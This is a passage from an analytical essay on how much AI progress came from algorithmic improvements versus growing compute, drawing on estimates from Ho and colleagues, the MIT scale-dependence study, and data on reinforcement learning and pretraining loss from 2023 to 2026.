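*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) uses the work of Ho and colleagues to explain another weakness of these statistical estimates. In their equation, every developer has the same methods in a given year, so a university lab's methods are as good as Anthropic's. In practice, a company can test its methods in small trials before deciding how much compute to use. The amount of compute then depends partly on the quality of the methods, which the researcher making the estimate can't see.

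The error can go in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the researcher credits compute with some of the gains from those methods and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with better methods might beat its rivals with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one. That would make compute look less useful than it is, and the researcher would overestimate algorithmic progress.

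Whitfill simulated both cases for training data, using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected and setting the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed methods vary between developers.

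His first guess is that the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. In experiments that keep methods fixed, the exponent on data in the scaling law is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 0.04. They divide a time trend by this exponent to get the rate of algorithmic progress, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. A ninth of threefold annual growth, on a logarithmic scale, is 13 per cent a year. Compute's share of the growth would then be about 92 per cent instead of 58. In the Epoch AI post, Ho calls this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

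The ninefold figure probably overstates the problem. The experimental exponent measures how fast the removable part of the loss falls. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no term for the part that no model can remove, so their exponent measures how fast the whole loss falls, which is much slower. Kaplan and colleagues also left that term out and got small exponents. Leaving it out should flatten the time trend too, so the two effects at least partly cancel in the ratio of the trend to the exponent. Ho and colleagues report that including the term made no practical difference to their halving time. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. His general objection still stands, but it doesn't show which way to adjust the estimate.

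One remedy is to compare only models that share a training recipe, so that compute varies and methods don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI researchers published with colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, takes this approach. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and then assumes:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

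Here k is the value of compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models per generation, and got an average of 0.168. They used that value to calculate b for every model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

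The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k differs so much between the three families. Llama 2's value of 0.20 gives a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1's value of 0.12 gives a twentyfold gain. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 family less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical error, the range is 1- to 50-fold. A second version of the estimate, which follows the models with the best methods instead of the highest capability, gives a ninefold gain, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

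By the same figures, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with roughly 54 per cent of the improvement coming from methods and 46 per cent from compute. But the researchers' range for methods alone, 0.1 to 0.5 units, is consistent with a compute share of anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent. Comparing models within a family reduces the error that Whitfill describes, but then twelve models from one company have to represent the whole industry. Mertens and colleagues addressed part of the error by including developer terms, which remove lasting differences between companies but can't correct for a company that saves its largest training run for its best training recipe.

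### What a share can establish

Compute was very likely one of the two main sources of measured progress. The published estimates of efficiency growth aren't precise enough to show whether it was the larger one. The case for compute looks strongest for frontier models before 2025, on tests of knowledge and mathematics. It is weaker when post-training gains count as methods, as in the tenfold estimate.

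Mertens and colleagues suggest that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Based on the Rosetta Stone figures, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, a little over half the recent pace. This estimate assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate without more compute, and that those methods would work as well in smaller runs.

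Compute's share of measured progress can't be used to test either assumption, because compute and methods grew together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* challenges the second assumption. It attributes close to 90 per cent of the efficiency gains it accounts for (on a logarithmic scale) to methods whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, progress at fixed compute could fall well below 0.3 units a year.

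## Whether better algorithms need larger scale to pay off

Splitting past progress between compute and methods assumes that a better method gives the same benefit at every compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a November 2025 paper from an MIT-led team that has since been revised, tests that assumption by training small language models with old and new methods.

The team treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A run with the new method and compute C/f(C) does as well as a run with the old method and compute C. The more f rises with C, the more the new method depends on scale.

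### Small gains from most changes

The team started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older or alternative version. They measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
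| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate estimates for activation, word order, normalisation and schedule predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but replacing all four parts at once gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore makes each look more important than it was.

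They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The Transformer reached the same loss with 7.9 times less compute, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The switch of architecture accounts for about sixfold in both figures, so the whole shortfall comes from the four later parts.

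The total rises to about 76-fold after including estimates from other research for better data (threefold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), which use only part of the network for each token. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained at this scale.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

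To look for it, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the Transformer's reducible loss but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's, so the gap widens as compute grows. The Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 (the total loss of 5.3 used above) and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. On the fitted curves, this efficiency advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

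Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues used a quite different, statistical method and attributed a 60-fold gain to the same transition, which is some evidence that the curves hold at least that far.

The later parts barely changed the slope. A Transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one, and the team treats the difference as negligible. That is fair for the range they tested, but if the trends were extrapolated from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP, the modern parts' advantage would nearly double.

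### The Chinchilla rebalancing as algorithmic progress

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers split compute between model size and data, which needed no new architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow about as fast as model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and calculates how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. The table applies the paper's formula to four compute budgets.

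| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the old rule | Tokens under the old rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 1.1-fold |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18-fold |

Under the old rule, data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute. By 10^22 FLOP the model has slightly less than one token per parameter, and most additional compute goes into parameters that it has too little text to train. At 10^18 FLOP the two rules give almost the same result, so a lab with that budget gains almost nothing by switching. As compute increases, the gain rises from 1.1-fold to 18-fold without any further algorithmic improvement.

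These figures assume that developers followed the old rule, and the team acknowledges that nobody knows how many did. DeepMind's Gopher suggests that practice was less extreme. With Gopher's compute budget, the old rule would have given about 720 billion parameters and 116 billion tokens, but DeepMind used 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, Gopher used about four times as much compute as necessary, while a model built by the rule would have used 13 times as much as necessary.

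### From 7.9-fold to 3,360-fold

The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow the old rule gives a 352-fold gain, the rebalancing gives 3.7-fold, and everything else, including mixture-of-experts, gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is only 6.5 times larger. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

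The 88 per cent overstates the share of progress that would vanish without scale, because it includes what the Transformer already gave small models. At 10^16 FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of about 20-fold, which is 37 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain in logarithmic terms. The remaining 63 per cent came from using the same methods with more compute.

Forethought makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training compute increased, but it would have grown 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Its doubling time rises from about 7 months to 13, so on these estimates a freeze in compute would have cut the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress by about half. A future freeze may slow progress more than that, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, and that gain can't be repeated.

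A yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with compute growing at the historical rate, and makes no discoveries. The model's efficiency would appear to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who projected the LSTM-based rate into a period of flat compute would predict gains that would not occur, because the apparent progress came from growing compute.

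### How far the extrapolation can carry

The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than the team's largest Transformer run, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. The total is much less certain than the conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress, which holds across the range.

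Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Settings matter a good deal; removing dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting in LSTMs, lowered a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If equally careful tuning made LSTMs scale better, the Transformer's growing advantage would partly reflect the extra work developers have put into scaling it.

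The team errs in the other direction on mixture-of-experts, which it counts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ widely, but either would strengthen the case that better algorithms need scale to pay off.

A larger omission is data, which the experiments hold fixed because losses on different text collections aren't comparable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with the changes in open training data over about the same period. The data went from about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to far larger collections filtered by programs that predict which text will help a model. Better data helped much more,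 although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Gains from data may not need scale at all. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones, which have enough compute to benefit from the discarded text.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to get some reward on their own. If a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. This suggests that reinforcement learning needs a minimum level of ability, which scale helped models reach, but nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes above that level.

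### Whether labs found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may have favoured large runs only because researchers expected compute to grow. Economists use the term directed technical change for inventors looking for ways to use whatever input is becoming plentiful. AI developers had little reason to pursue a method that helped only small runs, and a lab short of compute could not have confirmed that a method for enormous runs worked. If so, researchers with fixed compute might find different methods.

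Some evidence suggests that small runs still have room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. This rate is well above the 1.5-fold a year they take from the MIT paper for small scales. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because faster chips also shorten training time and GPT-2 had about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the MIT experiments.

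Interviews with people working to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open model, suggest that each further 1 per cent of speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost held, doubling the speed would take about 70 such steps and cost around $175,000, far less than a frontier training run. The cost per step presumably rises as contributors use up the easy ideas.

An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Several teams of similar skill would each get the same amount of compute for experiments. Half would try to improve training runs of 10^18 FLOP, and the other half runs of 10^22 FLOP. After a few years, an independent group would test every team's methods at both sizes. If useful methods inherently need scale, the small-run teams would run out of ideas early, and the large-run teams' best methods would show most of their advantage at 10^22 FLOP. If past searches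 were biased, the small-run teams would keep improving and would beat the others at 10^18 FLOP.

The MIT account rests on only two changes in eleven years. A trial with a handful of teams could easily miss a discovery as rare as the Transformer, so finding none would prove little. The search-bias reading is plausible but untested, and nobody has produced a method that helps small runs as much as the Transformer helped large ones.

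### The compute it takes to find a method

Researchers mostly find methods by running experiments, even methods that work equally well at every size. Some of these experiments need little compute. The MIT team's final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the Transformer's advantage was already visible at about 10^15 FLOP. By contrast, a lab confined to runs of 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP would have seen almost no benefit from the Chinchilla rebalancing. Forethought argues that larger budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to spot, because at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

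Developers' budgets suggest that they value experiments highly. Epoch AI estimates from rough figures that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The total comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. For GPT-4.5's final run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The press reports relied on documents from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter. Still, if the estimated cost of the final runs were off by a factor of two, their share would be between 5 and 20 per cent.

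Denain and Wu calculated the fairly similar shares at MiniMax and Z.ai using total spending from the companies' stock-market filings. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models and falls from about 23 to 12 per cent without them. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, both far less than OpenAI. Only MiniMax's figure fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might copy what works and skip much of the experimentation.

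The best measurements come from OLMo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that development took 82.2 per cent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours and final runs took the rest. The total excludes the GPU-hours used to generate synthetic data, which the developers produced on another machine. Chips can sit idle during experiments, but this hardly affects the result, since development also used 80.9 per cent of the chips' energy.

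For an earlier set of models, development took about 50 per cent of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, which each need their own trials. Development took 68.5 per cent of the compute for pretraining, 91 to 93 per cent for reinforcement learning, and 97.5 per cent for the stage between them, which trains on selected data. If post-training keeps getting more complicated, experiments may take an even larger share.

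However, much of this compute goes to failed runs, tuning a particular model's settings and, at the companies, models that never reach the public, rather than to discovering algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the spending by assuming that a company divides its research budget as efficiently as it can. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company gets 1 per cent more of that input. For example, a company that spent half its research budget on experimental compute would get about 0.5 per cent more research effort from 1 per cent more of that compute. The published shares don't fit this calculation directly, because they are shares of compute spending and leave out salaries. But they do show that developers with very different budgets are all willing to spend several times as much on experiments as on their final runs.

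The split also means that a developer could still enlarge its final runs if its total compute stopped growing. In 2024, OpenAI could in principle have made its final runs about ten times larger by moving all its other compute to them, and so captured more of the gains that depend on scale. But it would have had no compute left to find the next method.

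## How the source of gains shifted between 2023 and 2026

Between early 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further) became only slightly better at predicting the next token, but the products it built on them improved enormously. If progress had needed better pretraining, it should have stalled, so this period is the closest thing the field has to a test of whether better pretraining is necessary. The test isn't clean, because OpenAI's total compute kept growing and went into experiments, reinforcement learning and longer answers.

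### Disappointing runs and GPT-4.5

Lee (2025) writes in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that* that GPT-4's success in March 2023 strengthened the idea that a much larger training run yields a much more capable model. In late 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest models were falling short of what the company wanted, and Bloomberg reported similar problems with Google's Gemini. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in Interconnects' *Scaling realities* that scaling could be working even while it disappointed people.

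Lambert had heard nothing from inside the labs to suggest the scaling laws were failing. The curves were starting to bend slightly away from a power law, but developers were correcting this by spending more. However, a scaling law relates compute to loss, which users don't experience. GPT-4 could already hold a normal conversation, so a better model would mostly make fewer mistakes on tasks people already assumed models could do. Releasing the next larger model was therefore a commercial gamble, even if it improved exactly as the curves predicted.

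Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* discusses a different reason for doubt. In a talk that December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as the field knew it was ending because developers had run out of internet text.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025. Figures from December 2026 show how well it did. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several base models with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

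| Model | Released | Base-model loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so better pretraining still seemed to help. But o1 had already gained more than 15 points with no measurable improvement in its base model, and o3 gained 22. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that they probably share a base model or use closely related ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

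Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as a system that selects between quick responses and longer thinking. On the original version of the index, Epoch AI scores o1-mini (September 2024) at 136.6 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0, a rise of 13 points in eleven months, while models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year.

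The difference is also large on individual tests. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8 per cent of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. Some of that rise probably reflects better scaffolds, and some may reflect public test problems in the training data, but these are unlikely to explain most of it.

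### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

The new gains came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that doesn't need more internet text. Developers apply it to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The program checks only the answer, but training reinforces all the text in a successful attempt, including the reasoning. Habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, therefore become more common without anyone labeling them as good. The model also learns to use much longer reasoning than before.

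*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning still depends on how good the base model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will have a success to learn from on fewer than 1 per cent of those problems. A better base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will have one on about 47 per cent of them. Better pretraining therefore lets a model learn from more problems during reinforcement learning.

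Pachocki writes that GPT-4 reasoned in steps well enough that OpenAI wanted to train that ability directly. So the gains of 2024 and 2025 probably depended on the scale pretraining had reached by 2023, even though they didn't require further scaling of pretraining. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

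It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes a model do reliably what its base model could do occasionally. If it mostly adds reliability, only better pretraining can raise the limit on its gains. That limit could still be very high, since raising a model's success rate from 1% to 95% makes it useful for many more jobs.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

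Ord had already objected to how much compute pretraining needs for each improvement, and in October 2025 he made a similar objection to reinforcement learning. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both plot scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One varies the compute used to answer questions, and the other varies the compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covers about a hundredfold range. He then looked at a later chart for o3.

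The last column of this table converts his figures into log-odds, which makes rises from different starting points easier to compare.

| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 0.8 |

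Getting from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 100 times the inference compute, or about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute therefore gives about the same gain as letting the model reason for three times as long.

Ord found the same ratio in later models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and on OpenAI's charts it did about as well as o1 would with three times as many tokens. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of coding and graduate-level science. That would fit the ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hadn't published the figure, so the GPT-5 comparison is only a weak check.

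He also thinks longer reasoning produced most of the original gain. In his example, reinforcement learning improved the model's answers somewhat even at a fixed length, but much more by letting it use about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for those extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

Scaling up the training itself took little extra compute at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Once the two use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Based on a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4, Ord thought that xAI had reached this point by July 2025 and that other companies weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a small increase in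 total training compute, after which most further gains would have to come from longer answers.

His most striking estimate is that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to give a boost as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. He reached it in three stages:

1. Each of the early GPT generations took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
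2. Outside estimates equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000.

The twofold difference in slope is fairly believable, though it comes mostly from one competition and one company's models. The million-fold figure is much less certain because it is the product of rough conversions. If the outside estimate in the second stage were 300-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the figure would drop to 90,000-fold. Ord's calculation also assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was in o1 and o3, and developers have strong reasons to improve it.

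For his broader conclusion, he also assumed that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled. He wrote that developers might have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence. Within months, OpenAI's base models began to improve faster than they had since GPT-3.5. This weakens his forecast, though it doesn't refute the reinforcement learning estimate he drew it from.

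Reasoning training in o1 was mostly a new method, not an increase in scale. Ord puts the extra training compute at about 1 per cent, and Epoch AI assumes at most 30 per cent for OpenAI's first reasoning models. Ordinary growth in training compute of either size could not explain a rise of 15 points. From o1 to GPT-5, reasoning training looks much more like scaling, with each large multiplication of reinforcement learning compute raising performance by a fairly predictable amount. The longer answers used more inference compute from the start.

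### What OpenAI disclosed about pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, also called the loss (L), of its base models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is e^L, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

OpenAI measured the perplexity of three models on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. Perplexity was about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 (log-perplexity 0.99), 2.5 for GPT-4 (0.91), and 2.1 for a 2026 model (0.76).

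On OpenAI's plot, pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply from GPT-5.3, in early 2026, to GPT-6.2 Astra, and is lower still for an unreleased internal model. In a METR post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the internal one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one.

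The factor of seven is approximate. There are few models on either side of the break, and several on the flat part seem to share a base model, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one model than to separate attempts at a better one.

Raschka thinks the figures confirm what he argued the year before, that pretraining wasn't reaching a plateau but was too boring to attract attention next to reinforcement learning and harnesses. This fits 2026 well, but it fits 2023 to 2025 less well because the base models OpenAI released in that period hardly improved. A flat loss doesn't mean that research stood still, though. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4, so OpenAI may have used better methods to get the same quality from a smaller model.

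### Whether the curve is an artefact

Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. A small sample makes the scores noisy, but the differences between models remain informative because every model predicts the same text, and an unusually hard sample would be hard for all of them. A bigger danger is that OpenAI's researchers may have chosen among methods using this same score, which would gradually favour methods that suit this particular sample.

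The choice of code as the test also matters. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on. If OpenAI put more code into the training mix in 2026, loss would fall further on code than on history or law, and the steep part of the curve could overstate how much the models improved in general. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. But a change of training mix seems unlikely to account for a sevenfold acceleration by itself.

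The flat part may hide some progress. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it can fit more text into each token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If it needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. GPT-4o would then be a real improvement over GPT-4, unless OpenAI has already corrected for this. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would avoid the problem and make it easier to compare models from different companies. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss for its MAI-2 base model (0.819) only because it had access to OpenAI's sample and used the same tokenizer.

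Pachocki associates a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning, and about 0.76 with groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He says these pairings were not predictions. Other things also improved along with the loss. For example, the mathematics results came from models with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 had.

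Kaplan's table is the best argument against judging a model's ability by its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, but Kaplan points out that a limit on pretraining loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

### Better methods or more compute

Even if the whole fall in loss is genuine, more compute may not have caused it, because better training methods and better data also lower the loss. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely show whether compute caused the fall.

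The scaling formula roughly estimates how much effective compute the fall in loss represents. If loss follows L = E + kC^(−a), where C is effective compute and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, then reducing loss from L₁ to L₂ takes ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a) times the effective compute. The exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues imply that a is about 0.154. Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, so the table shows results for three values.

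| Assumed E | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (0.904 to 0.876) | GPT-4o to a 2026 model (0.904 to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.9-fold | 65-fold |

On these assumptions, GPT-4.5's improvement in prediction was equivalent to less than a doubling of effective compute. If OpenAI spent ten times as much on its final run as on GPT-4o's, the return was poor, and the press reports of late 2024 were right about more than users' expectations. But the exponents come from general text and may not hold for code. GPT-4o may also have been trained with better methods or on more code, which would make GPT-4.5 look worse by comparison.

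The 18-fold gain to the 2026 model could have come entirely from 18 times the compute, entirely from 18-fold better methods, or from some combination of the two. Patel and Han provide some evidence that better methods alone can produce large gains. They trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

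If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Two years at that rate would account for a factor of about 3.5 of the 18. The remaining factor of 5 would have to come from more compute or from methods that OpenAI hasn't published. This split is rough because Patel and Han's models were tiny by OpenAI's standards and some methods help more at larger scale.

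According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. So a frontier company could release much better models in 2026 without matching the largest training run of 2025. But the exceptions may well be Anthropic's largest and most capable models.

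### Which kind of scale the evidence supports

Evidence from 2023 to 2025 counts heavily against the claim that the next large gains always need larger pretraining runs. Someone who predicted this just before o1 came out would have been wrong within a few months. The evidence also counts against a strong scaling view that relies on pretraining alone, but not against Amodei's broader version or the weak view.

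Training compute as a whole also explains the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 poorly. A small increase in it came with a larger gain than GPT-4.5's much better base model brought. The claim that scale contributed the largest share of gains therefore fails for training compute over that period. The claim might hold if it includes the compute that reasoning models use to answer, since Ord attributes most of the initial gain to their longer working. But a developer had to find a way to train models to use that extra compute before it was worth using.

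The evidence fits a weaker dependence on pretraining quite well. Reinforcement learning needed a base model that sometimes succeeded at the task, and OpenAI had one after GPT-4. Since early 2026, base models and the later stages of training have improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this year's progress. Forecasters who watched only pretraining in 2024 would have missed the reasoning models. Extending the flat trend from 2023 to 2025 would also have failed to predict the renewed gains from pretraining.

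None of this tests what would happen if compute stopped growing. OpenAI held the quality of its base models roughly constant for almost three years, but it spent more on compute each year and could use the extra chips to try reinforcement learning, longer answers and new pretraining methods.

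## What the major labs say and spend

People who expect progress to depend on scale often say the major labs agree with them, but the statements they usually cite are old and don't all make the same claim. Agreement among lab leaders would be some evidence, because they see unreleased models and failed training runs that outsiders don't.

The chapter *Scaling* lists OpenAI, Amodei and the safety company Conjecture (all 2023) and DeepMind's safety team (2022) as proponents of the strong view. It quotes only the DeepMind team, which wrote that there are "not many more fundamental innovations needed for AGI". The next sentence, about scaled-up models trained with human feedback, ends with "should suffice", which the chapter added in brackets. That may be a fair reading, but "not many more" could still mean a few more innovations. A safety team doesn't set its company's research strategy, and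 all four sources predate reasoning models.

### What the labs said in 2025 and 2026

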